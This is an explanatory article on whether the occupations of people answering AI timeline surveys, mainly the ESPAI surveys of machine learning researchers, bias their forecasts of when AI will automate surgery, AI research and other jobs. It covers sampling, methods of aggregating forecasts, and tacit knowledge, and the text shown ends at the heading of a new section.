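# Does a survey respondent's occupation bias forecasts of when AI will automate work?

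## What AI timeline surveys ask, and what would count as bias

AI timeline surveys ask people when they expect artificial intelligence to reach some level of ability, such as doing a particular job better than the people who do it now. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of the longest-running series, a 2016 survey sent to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey did not include surgeons. The researchers who answered put a 50% chance on machines outperforming surgeons by 2053. They expected machines to overtake truck drivers by 2027, retail workers by 2031, and machine learning researchers decades after surgeons.

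Surgeons might give a different date than AI researchers for when AI will automate surgery, and it isn't obvious whose date would deserve more trust. Researchers know more about how the technology is improving, while surgeons know more about what an operation involves, including what textbooks leave out. People in either profession might also have trouble imagining themselves replaced.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

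The 2016 survey was the first in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the series and repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the first paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017, across all subjects.

AI Impacts invites people to its surveys based on their publication record. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. A surgeon or an economist is invited only if they have published in one of these venues.

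The results people quote most often concern all human work at once, which AI Impacts asks about in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. A surgical robot that a surgeon steers does not qualify because it is aided, and neither does an autonomous one that costs more per operation than the surgeon.

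The two questions go to different respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, 1,714 people dated HLMI and 774 dated FAOL. Those in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. So at most 774 of the survey's 2,778 respondents gave a date for surgeons. Each of the four is a *target occupation*, the job whose automation the respondent is forecasting, as distinct from the job the respondent holds. The two are the same when AI researchers forecast the automation of AI research.

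The instructions also specify what kind of event respondents should consider. In its questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to ignore any aspect of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Work is feasible to automate if a machine could do it, while adoption means that somebody actually uses a machine to do it. For the narrower tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" more exactly as something one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement in less than a year if it chose to.

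Suppose that in 2045 a machine can perform any operation better than a surgeon and for less money, but hospitals don't start using it until 2060 because regulators want trials, insurers want to know who pays for mistakes, and patients are wary. The right answer to the ESPAI question is 2045. A surgeon may well know more than a programmer about the causes of the fifteen-year delay, but that knowledge doesn't affect the answer. However, Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents think about adoption when asked about occupations, despite the instruction to ignore it.

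### From individual answers to a single date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them say how many years it will take until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that the event will have happened within three fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years in the 2023 survey. A date such as 2053 is therefore calculated from these answers and is not an average of dates that people wrote down.

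The analysts then draw a smooth curve through each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve gives the probability that the event has happened within *t* years:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability come to 1. The analysts fit the curve by least squares, choosing the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. The curve starts at zero today and always climbs towards 100%, so it can represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen only as a very long tail.

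Finally the analysts average the curves, year by year. The aggregate date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

Take two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, who are dating the automation of surgery.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Ben | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |

Both sets of answers fit a gamma curve with k close to 3. Ana's θ is roughly 4 years and Ben's is five times as long. At 20 years, the probability is about 90% on Ana's curve and about 10% on Ben's. The average is 50%, so the aggregate date is 20 years from now, even though Ana thinks the event will very probably have happened by then and Ben thinks it very probably will not. Averaging their two 50% dates would have given 30 years.

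The average curve reaches 10% after about 6 years, when Ben's own curve is still below 1%, and reaches 90% only after about 80 years, when Ana has long been certain. In a real survey, the early part of the aggregate curve also mostly reflects the respondents who expect fast progress, and the late part mostly those who doubt it.

Adding a third respondent who gives exactly Ben's answers moves the aggregate date from 20 years to about 33, although nobody has changed their mind. The date therefore depends on who is in the sample and in what proportion.

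Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps, fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves, call for judgement. Any comparison between professions therefore has to use the same method for each, or the difference in method may produce a gap between their forecasts.

The latest results are from the 2024 round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 1,580 are the respondents left in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in October 2026 that the aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, but of FAOL only by 2098.

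| ESPAI round | Publication venues | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The newest answers are older than their publication date suggests, since they predate every AI system released in 2025 and 2026.

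### What "bias" can mean

People who call these forecasts biased may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, bias means only that groups differ. In 2016, respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those who had taken it in North America the figure was 74 years. In 2023, the Asian-educated respondents' forecast was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's. These are large gaps between people in the same profession who answered the same question, but they don't show which group is more accurate. Both could be too late or too early, and there is no particular reason to trust the midpoint.

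Likewise, if surgeons and AI researchers were found to give different forecasts, at least one group's forecast would need correcting, but the gap would not show which. A gap of ten or fifteen years would not be remarkable, because AI researchers in 2016 differed by that much among themselves. Their median forecast for surgeons was about 31 years away among those educated in Asia and about 46 among those educated in Europe.

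Two groups can give different forecasts without disagreeing. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the staff at the AI developer Anthropic think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The groups were forecasting different work, so both could be right.

A more serious complaint is *systematic error*, meaning that a group's forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction. It is measured by the signed error, the forecast date minus the actual date. If machines come to outperform surgeons in 2040, the 2053 forecast has a signed error of +13 years, and the plus sign means that the event came sooner than forecast. One such miss would be weak evidence of bias, because 2053 was only the even-odds point of a wide distribution, and the researchers surveyed also put considerable probability on earlier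 years. Detecting bias takes many forecasts, and even then the errors need careful interpretation because AI milestones are not independent. A single unexpected advance in the underlying methods can bring twenty milestones forward together, so twenty errors with the same sign may reflect one surprise.

Nobody can yet calculate the error in the forecasts for surgery. For HLMI, the forecast date moved from 2061 to 2042, so researchers in 2024 expected it much sooner than researchers in 2016 had. The 2016 respondents may have been biased towards lateness, but this change doesn't establish that, because the 2024 date is also a forecast rather than an outcome, and the 2024 respondents were drawn from a different and broader set of authors. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge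 of the non-technical factors that shape what happens.

The remaining complaint is that the *sample* may not resemble the population it stands for. The list of invitees may already favor one view (selection bias), or the people who reply may hold different views from those who don't (non-response bias). Non-response bias is a particular concern when only about one invitee in ten replies, as in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its invitations. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, having too few of them makes the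 aggregate forecast later, while having too many optimists would make it earlier, so the net direction is not obvious.

A larger sample does not fix this. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the previous one, so the uncertainty band around the aggregate curve narrowed. Grace and colleagues explain that the narrower band reflects a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, and that individual respondents' predictions had not converged.

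Whether a sample is misleading also depends on the claim it is used to support. The absence of surgeons from ESPAI doesn't matter if the claim is that machine learning authors expect machines to outperform surgeons by 2053. It does matter if a newspaper reports that "experts expect" this, since many readers would take the experts on surgery to be surgeons. A faulty sample can still produce a good forecast, and a flawless sample of AI researchers would reproduce whatever errors they share.

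If forecasts do vary with the respondent's occupation, several explanations compete:

- People may set a later date for their own work than the evidence warrants, out of pride, self-interest or a failure of imagination. This would be an *own-job effect*, extra time that remains after allowing for how optimistic the group is in general and how hard the job is.
- Each profession may hold information that the others lack, with researchers better informed about what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and practitioners better informed about what the job requires.
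- The variation may come from the survey itself, through who received an invitation, who replied, or a *framing effect*, in which the wording or format of a question changes the answers while the event stays the same.
- The target occupations may really differ in difficulty, so that AI researchers who expect their own job to outlast surgery are simply correct about the two jobs.

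## The view that respondents protect their own profession

ESPAI asks about four occupations, and AI researcher is the only one that the respondents hold themselves. In 2016 they expected it to be automated last by a wide margin, with dates between 2096 and 2140 depending on where they had studied.

Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated from a chart that the combined forecast for all respondents was about 88 years, or 2104. Grace and colleagues do not report this number, but they tabulate the answers by the region where respondents took their undergraduate degree. The table below gives the number of years from 2016 until automation has a 50% chance of being feasible, with Peter's reading in the first column for AI researchers.

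| | All respondents | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 15 | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 37 | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | about 88 | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 122 | 131 | 169 | 104 |

An average of several groups' curves always crosses 50% between the earliest and latest groups' dates. Peter's 88 years is near the bottom of the range from 80 to 124, so the table is compatible with his reading. The table can't confirm it, because about a sixth of respondents studied elsewhere or have no record of where they studied.

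The order of the jobs is more reliable than the dates. AI research comes at least 33 years after surgery in all three regions. It is also the only one of the four jobs that comes after HLMI, which the 2016 respondents put 45 years away. If both forecasts were taken literally, machines would be able to do every task in AI research better and more cheaply than people at least 35 years before they could do the job. Different respondents answered the two questions, and the discrepancy isn't confined to the respondents' own work, since FAOL also comes long after HLMI. The discrepancy still doesn't affect their date for surgery.

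Only 97 respondents gave a date for FAOL in 2016, so each region's date is based on perhaps 25 to 30 people. The Asian-educated group put the automation of AI research five years after the automation of all occupations, which is impossible because AI research is one of those occupations.

Less can be tabulated for the later rounds, because Grace and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 dates for individual occupations only as points on charts, and Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gives dates only for HLMI and FAOL. However, Grace and colleagues did report how far the 50% dates moved between 2022 and 2023, using trimmed means (averages that leave out the most extreme answers).

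| | Years closer in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Respondent's own pick for one of the last jobs | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

In little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which respondents expected AI to automate their own job moved about 22 years earlier. People who refused to imagine being replaced would not have moved their forecasts that far. But respondents could still be adding years to their honest estimate to protect their profession, since the estimate could fall while the added years stayed the same. Forecasts for more distant events moved more, whether or not the events concerned respondents' own work, so distance seems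 to be the main factor in the size of the shifts.

### The write-in answers and the skipped question

In 2023 respondents also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the job families of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The largest family was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners and technical workers (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

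People who work with computers named computing and mathematical jobs more often than any others, which is what an own-job effect would produce. But that job family is much broader than AI research and includes software developers, database administrators, actuaries and mathematicians. Even if all 91 people who named it meant AI research, the next four families received 221 answers, so most respondents who named a job in the top five families named a job other than their own.

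The count also has no base rate, because nobody knows how often nurses or electricians would name a computing job if asked the same question. If they named one just as often, the 91 answers would reflect a common opinion about computing rather than the respondents' profession. Respondents may also name jobs they know well because those come to mind first. The question was in the same block as the four listed occupations, so "AI researcher" and "surgeon" may have been fresh in their minds.

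Another small clue comes from the question that respondents skipped most often, according to AI Impacts. It asked when AI researchers would become fully automatable, in the version where respondents give the years for fixed probabilities. Of those who saw it, 90.3% answered, compared with an average of 96% for the survey's ordinary questions.

Something about the question on fully automated AI researchers put people off, perhaps the thought of their own replacement or confusion about what such a researcher would be. Tiredness doesn't explain the skipped answers very well, and neither does difficulty putting a year on a remote event. The FAOL question came later in the same block and concerned a more remote event, yet fewer people skipped it.

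Judging by the number who dated FAOL, a little over 400 people saw this version of the question, so whatever the reason, only about two dozen more people skipped it than would have at the average rate. The skipped answers can't have distorted the aggregate date much either. If all the skippers would have answered "never", the date would move from the year when the other respondents' average curve reaches 50% to the year when it reaches 55%.

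### Motives for misdating one's own job, or everyone else's

Self-esteem, job security, or the habit of thinking one's own work exceptional could lead people to forecast too late a date for the automation of their own job. These explanations are conjectures about what respondents think, so they have to be judged by their predictions.

*Self-esteem* would make people reluctant to grant a machine the skills they are proudest of. Machine learning researchers use those skills to write papers, so the reluctance should show up in questions about papers as well as questions about their jobs. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI could take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine learning conference, without further human help. That was the third latest forecast among 39 tasks. The two later ones were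 for mathematical research, with 22 years for proving new theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years for solving a famous open problem. AI researchers therefore expected machines to match their own research slightly sooner than mathematicians' research. They also expected AI to be able to wire a new house only two years before it could write the paper. If professional pride strongly affected the forecasts, respondents should have put their own research later than mathematicians' research, or at least left a wider gap between writing papers and tasks that aren't research.

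Forecasts of 80 to 124 years are decades longer than a concern for job security would predict. A researcher who worries about losing work only needs the date to fall after retirement, and 40 years would be long enough for nearly anyone. Respondents would also gain little by giving late dates, because the answers are anonymous and no single reply affects whether anybody builds an automated researcher. The concern could still bias forecasts through wishful thinking, in which case the effect should be strongest among the young, who have the most working years to lose.

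The third motive comes from knowing one's own job in more detail than other jobs. A researcher remembers a failed experiment that took a month to understand, but pictures a truck driver as someone who just steers. If this explains the answers, people in every profession should predict that their own work will be automated late, and the effect should shrink once they read a detailed description of the other job. This tendency is a bias only to the extent that the difficulties they remember don't slow machines down, since otherwise it reflects knowledge of the job.

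Researchers depend on grants, investment and public interest, so they may instead *promote their field* by exaggerating how soon it will deliver. That would make their dates for other people's jobs, such as truck driving and surgery, too early, while their date for AI research could still be reasonable. A researcher intent on promotion might also give too early a date for AI research, since a machine that does AI research is the most impressive product the field could offer.

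Peter suggests that researchers tell funders that AI will solve problems within a researcher's career, and tell voters that it won't cause mass unemployment until today's workers have retired. This would explain why respondents forecast HLMI early and FAOL late. It doesn't fit the forecasts for single occupations well, because someone trying to calm voters would be unlikely to say that machines could soon replace truck drivers and retail salespeople. Peter himself found the size of the effect strange, and noted that his explanation would mean most machine learning researchers are either lying or have very little idea when HLMI will arrive.

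If researchers want to promise results within their own careers, those with ten working years left have to name earlier dates than those with forty. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the 2016 forecasts for HLMI and found no reliable link with seniority. The estimate had more senior researchers expecting a slightly longer wait, but it was smaller than its standard error. In 2023 Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of time in the field. They also compared respondents in industry and academia, whose incentives to promote the field might differ, but the only notable differences they report are by gender and region of study. All of these checks concern HLMI, so they could have missed a tendency to promote the field that affected only the dates for particular jobs.

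Any of the protective motives would have to be widespread to explain the 2016 dates. Suppose AI research were as hard to automate as surgery, so that an unbiased answer was 37 years, but some respondents couldn't accept the idea and answered "never". If a quarter of them did so, the average curve would reach 50% only when the average for the other three-quarters reached 67%. With a curve of the same shape as Ana's and Ben's, that moves the forecast from 37 years to about 47. Nearly half of all respondents would have to answer "never" to produce the 88-year forecast for AI research. If fewer people were biased, the rest must have had some other reason to expect AI research to take much longer than surgery.

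### Reasons to expect AI research to come late

One such reason is that automated AI research would speed up the automation of everything else. Once machines can do AI research better and more cheaply than people, a laboratory can run many copies of them at once. AI then improves faster, and machines that can do the remaining jobs follow soon afterwards. On this argument, a respondent who expects a few occupations to remain unautomated until 2130 has to put the automation of AI research close to 2130 as well, whether or not they take pride in their profession.

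The same reasoning also applies in reverse. Someone confident that machines will do AI research by 2035 should expect them to do every other job by about then. So the argument implies that AI research and the *last* job will be automated at about the same time, but it doesn't establish when. It also doesn't establish how much earlier surgery should be automated than AI research.

In aggregate, the 2016 respondents did not answer as if they accepted the argument for a fast feedback loop, which would leave a few years between the automation of AI research and the automation of all occupations. European-educated respondents put the two 51 years apart, and North American-educated respondents put them 45 years apart. The aggregates may combine the forecasts of people who accept the argument with those of people who doubt it, but gaps this long suggest that the doubters strongly influenced the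 results or that many respondents did not connect the two questions.

ESPAI also asks some respondents to rate the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

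The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so they do consider their own replacement possible. Researchers at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

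A newer poll offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% thought that AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, another 21% expected this within two years, and only 3% said it would never happen. The sample is small, and a system that improves itself with little human help could still need some human researchers.

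ESPAI's data would allow a better test. AI Impacts has released the anonymized 2023 responses, and it randomly assigned people to the feedback question and to the occupation questions. If the two assignments were independent, about 80 people should have received both. Those who find the feedback argument convincing should forecast a much shorter gap between AI research and FAOL than those who don't. If both groups forecast the same gap, their views on the argument don't explain the late dates.

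Respondents may also be judging the jobs themselves and think that research is harder than surgery. Surgery needs hands or an equally deft robot, while an AI researcher can work entirely at a computer. AI research might therefore seem easier to automate, and machines have already taken over much of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of November 2026.

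In 2016, however, respondents expected robots to gain manual skills quickly. They gave machines a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop employee in under 6 years, and of assembling any LEGO set in under 9. Someone who expects robots to be dexterous soon will also expect surgery to be automated early. If respondents were too optimistic about robots, that error accounts for part of the gap between their forecasts for surgery and for AI research.

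They also expected other people's intellectual work to take a long time to automate. They thought AI was 43 years away from proving publishable theorems, which put it later than surgery. That is about half the time they gave AI research, but the theorem question was about a task and the AI research question was about a whole occupation. AI researcher is the only research job among the four occupations in ESPAI, so the survey can't show whether respondents think research jobs in general will last or just their own. Adding "mathematician" or "physicist" to the list would help.

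The gap between surgery and AI research in 2016 was about 51 years, on Peter's reading. It is the sum of the real difference between the two jobs, any years that respondents added to their own, and any years that they took off surgery:

51 = real difference + protection + promotion

ESPAI measures only the total gap of 51 years, not how much of it comes from a real difference between the jobs, from protection or from promotion. The gap could be entirely real, or there could be no real difference, with protection adding 25 years and promotion 26. The survey is solid evidence of the order in which AI researchers expect the jobs to be automated. It can't establish their reasons, because the sample includes no surgeons, truck drivers or retail salespeople to compare them with.

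## The view that each profession knows something the others do not

AI researchers could have predicted too early a date for the automation of surgery, even without wanting to promote their field, because they don't know what an operation involves. A good forecast for surgery needs both *technology knowledge* (what AI can do and how it is improving) and *task knowledge* (what the job requires). AI researchers have more technology knowledge than surgeons but far less task knowledge.

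AI research is the only one of ESPAI's four occupations for which the respondents have both kinds of knowledge. Their date for it may therefore be the best informed, and their dates for the other three may leave out difficulties that only drivers, salespeople and surgeons know about. If so, learning more about surgery would lead respondents to forecast a later date for it, which would narrow the 51-year gap between surgery and AI research.

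### One operation, two lists

For example, an outsider who has watched a video of keyhole gallbladder removal might list five steps: make small cuts and insert a camera and instruments, find the gallbladder, clip and cut the duct and artery attached to it, free it from the liver, and take it out and close the cuts.

A surgeon might add three more difficulties. Inflamed tissue tears easily, so the surgeon feels through the instruments how hard it is safe to pull. If an artery bleeds unexpectedly, the blood blocks the view, and a clip placed in haste can close the main bile duct. Scarring can also make it unsafe to continue as planned, so the surgeon has to decide to stop and either switch to open surgery or leave part of the gallbladder behind.

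Suppose a forecaster thinks that machines have a 90% chance of mastering each of the outsider's five steps by 2040, and a 60% chance for each of the surgeon's three. A machine has to master every step to do the operation, so if the steps are independent, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. If a single advance in robotics would solve all of them, the operation has the same probability as its hardest step.

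| | Steps independent | One advance solves all |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's five steps | 59% | 90% |
| With the surgeon's three added | 13% | 60% |

The outsider's list gives better-than-even odds by 2040 in both columns. With the surgeon's additions, the odds are better than even only if the steps are closely related. Adding a step can never raise the probability, so it either leaves the date unchanged or makes it later.

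The surgeon knows which steps are on the list, but an AI researcher can better judge how hard each step is for a machine and whether one advance would solve several at once. In this example, whether one advance would solve several steps changes the answer about as much as the three extra steps do.

Knowledge of the technology can also shorten the list, because machines don't have to operate the way people do. If a scan could show which tissue was fragile, a machine might not need a sense of touch. Removing touch from the list raises the 13% to 21%.

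If surgeons gave a later date than AI researchers, the reason could be either their knowledge of the task or a wish to protect their profession. Operating-room nurses and retired surgeons could help separate these explanations, since they know the operation but wouldn't lose their jobs to a robotic surgeon. If they gave the same late date as working surgeons, knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

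### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was driving, a skill that nobody acquires by studying the theory of the motorcar. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the labor economist David Autor applies the idea to automation. He explains that a conventional computer program follows steps a programmer has written down, so engineers can't program a task that nobody can describe. He calls this limit Polanyi's paradox. His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

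Outsiders tend to underestimate a job because they learn about it from textbooks, job descriptions and conversation, which contain only what workers can put into words. The surgeon's list above is incomplete too. A surgeon may not be able to explain how much resistance means that tissue is about to tear, and wouldn't think to list "pick up a dropped swab" as a step.

People can sense a difficulty without being able to describe it, though, so asking surgeons to forecast a date may draw on knowledge that they would leave out of a description. But nobody can inspect a hunch, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from experience and how much from pride.

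Insiders can make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much of their work a machine has to copy. A surgeon might reason that no machine can acquire a skill that nobody can explain. That holds for conventional programs, but Autor had already described machine learning as a way around the problem, because a system that learns from human examples can infer rules that people follow without knowing them. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs, although nobody has written down the rules for doing so. Surgery may be harder to learn this way, because a video of an operation doesn't record what the surgeon's hands felt, and there are fewer recordings of emergencies than of routine cases.

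Engineers can also change the work so that the difficult part disappears. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) describe how the robotics company Kiva Systems solved warehouse navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor, which the robots used to locate themselves. In construction, builders move part of the work to a factory, where robots don't have to cope with weather or an uneven site. If asked what makes the job hard to automate, a warehouse worker might well have mentioned navigation, and would have been right about robots in an unmodified warehouse.

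### Machine-learning researchers judge 70 occupations

AI specialists also judged other people's work in a well-known exercise by Frey and Osborne, who worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable (1) or not (0). For each, they asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform its tasks, given enough data. They gave a 1 only if they thought *all* the tasks were automatable, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

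The labellers learned about the tasks from the job descriptions and task lists in the O\*NET database. O\*NET regularly surveys people in each occupation, so workers did contribute indirectly, but only what they could put into words.

Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O\*NET ratings, which covered dexterity, cramped working conditions, originality, knowledge of fine arts, and social skills such as persuasion. They used the model to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Their estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk, over "perhaps a decade or two", therefore depends on judgements about 70 jobs.

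To check the model, the researchers repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures how well the model reproduced the researchers' labels, so it shows that they judged consistently, but not that they judged correctly. If they had overlooked the same kind of hidden difficulty in every job, the model would have reproduced that mistake.

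Frey and Osborne acknowledged that researchers who label jobs may subconsciously skew the data to fit their beliefs, and they hoped that the O\*NET ratings would correct some mistakes. But the ratings can mislead too. Frey and Osborne mentioned that earlier attempts to use O\*NET to rank jobs by how easily companies could move them abroad put lawyers and judges among the easiest and data entry keyers among the hardest.

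The labellers did not consider surgery easy to automate. They gave "Physicians and Surgeons" a 0, and the model put the probability of automation at 0.42%, the 15th lowest of the 702 occupations. That category includes doctors who never operate, but the probability was even lower, at 0.36%, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, whom the researchers hadn't labelled. For computer and information research scientists, the nearest category to AI researchers, it was 1.5%.

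Three years later, ESPAI's respondents expected surgery to be automated decades before AI research. Frey and Osborne's figures are all too close to zero to show that surgery is harder to automate, but they don't suggest that it is much easier. One possible reason for the difference is that the labellers had a description of the work. O\*NET's scale for manual dexterity uses open-heart surgery as its example of a high level. ESPAI's respondents saw only the word "Surgeon". The two exercises also differed in who took part and what they were asked, so the comparison can't establish that the descriptions mattered. An experiment that gave a job description to a random half of ESPAI's respondents could test this.

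### Researchers judge their own subfields

AI researchers also differ in what they know about the technology, since someone who works on language may know little about robotic grasping. In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, describes asking people with about twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. He collected answers from 2012 to 2017.

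Most said 10% or less. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Claire Cardie's 20% for natural language processing was unusually high. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint satisfaction problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

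The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same average rate. If a subfield covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, so 380 years remain. Mitchell's answer leaves 372 years when counted from 2020 instead of 2012. That is also the median for Hanson's whole sample in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI).

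ESPAI included a similar question in 2016, but researchers could answer it regardless of how long they had worked in their subfield. AI Impacts applied the same calculation to their answers.

| Sample | Responses | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | about 15 | 372 |
| ESPAI 2016, all | 107 | 36 |
| Less than 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
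| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Much of the gap between the two surveys seems to come from experience. One interpretation is that veterans know more about the problems and have seen more promising methods fail. ESPAI respondents' answers also implied a longer wait when they named a narrow subfield (44 years) than when they named machine learning or deep learning as a whole (32 years). This difference makes sense if people see more obstacles in an area they know in detail. Otherwise it is odd, because human-level machine learning would seem to require human-level performance in each subfield.

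However, the calculation would produce a gap even if veterans and newcomers agreed about everything. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in 15 years and another 15% in the next five. A veteran of all 20 years would report 20%, which implies 80 more years at the same rate. A newcomer who saw only the last five would report 15%, or 3% a year, which implies about 27 more years. About 67% of ESPAI's respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. Hanson recorded nine people's views on this, and four also saw a speedup, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown.

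Neither survey asked these people for a date at this point; Hanson and AI Impacts calculated the dates from their answers. A researcher could report 5% progress and still expect a breakthrough next year. Extending Cardie's 20% in 2013 at a constant rate gives human-level language processing in 2093, which doesn't allow for a jump like the one language models made within the following decade. So Hanson's survey is better evidence of how much experienced researchers thought was left to do than of how long they thought it would take.

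### The dispute over privileged access

Some critics think AI researchers' knowledge doesn't qualify them to forecast. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that the 2023 ESPAI treated its respondents as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge". In their view, asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain the researchers are and how much they disagree. They also cite work in the sociology of technology which suggests that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed from it.

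In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers about their attitudes and worries instead of dates. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, a quarter disagreed, and a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed. They conclude that there is more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. But their results mainly show disagreement, and people who disagree can each be quite certain. The study compared researchers with the British public, who are much further from the technology than one remove, so it couldn't directly test the claim about certainty.

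ESPAI does record each respondent's uncertainty, but most of it disappears when a newspaper reports only the 50% date.

Grace and colleagues had conceded part of the objection two years earlier. They wrote that researchers' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", and that the answers vary so widely that only some can be close to it. They defended the survey by arguing that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, and recommended using it alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. But they maintained that AI researchers are "among the best-positioned" people to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and have watched it progress.

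That is a good reason to ask researchers about AI in general, but it covers only half of what a forecaster needs to know to predict when surgery will be automated. Grace and colleagues don't argue that researchers are better placed than surgeons to make that prediction for an operation.

The claim about certainty could also apply to occupations. AI researchers are outsiders to surgery, so they may be too sure of when AI will automate it, whether or not their date is too early. Surgeons may be too sure about what AI can't do. If both groups answered ESPAI's questions, analysts could compare the gaps between each person's 10% and 90% years. On the sociologists' account, each group should give a wider range than the other for its own field.

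## The view that sampling and question wording create the differences

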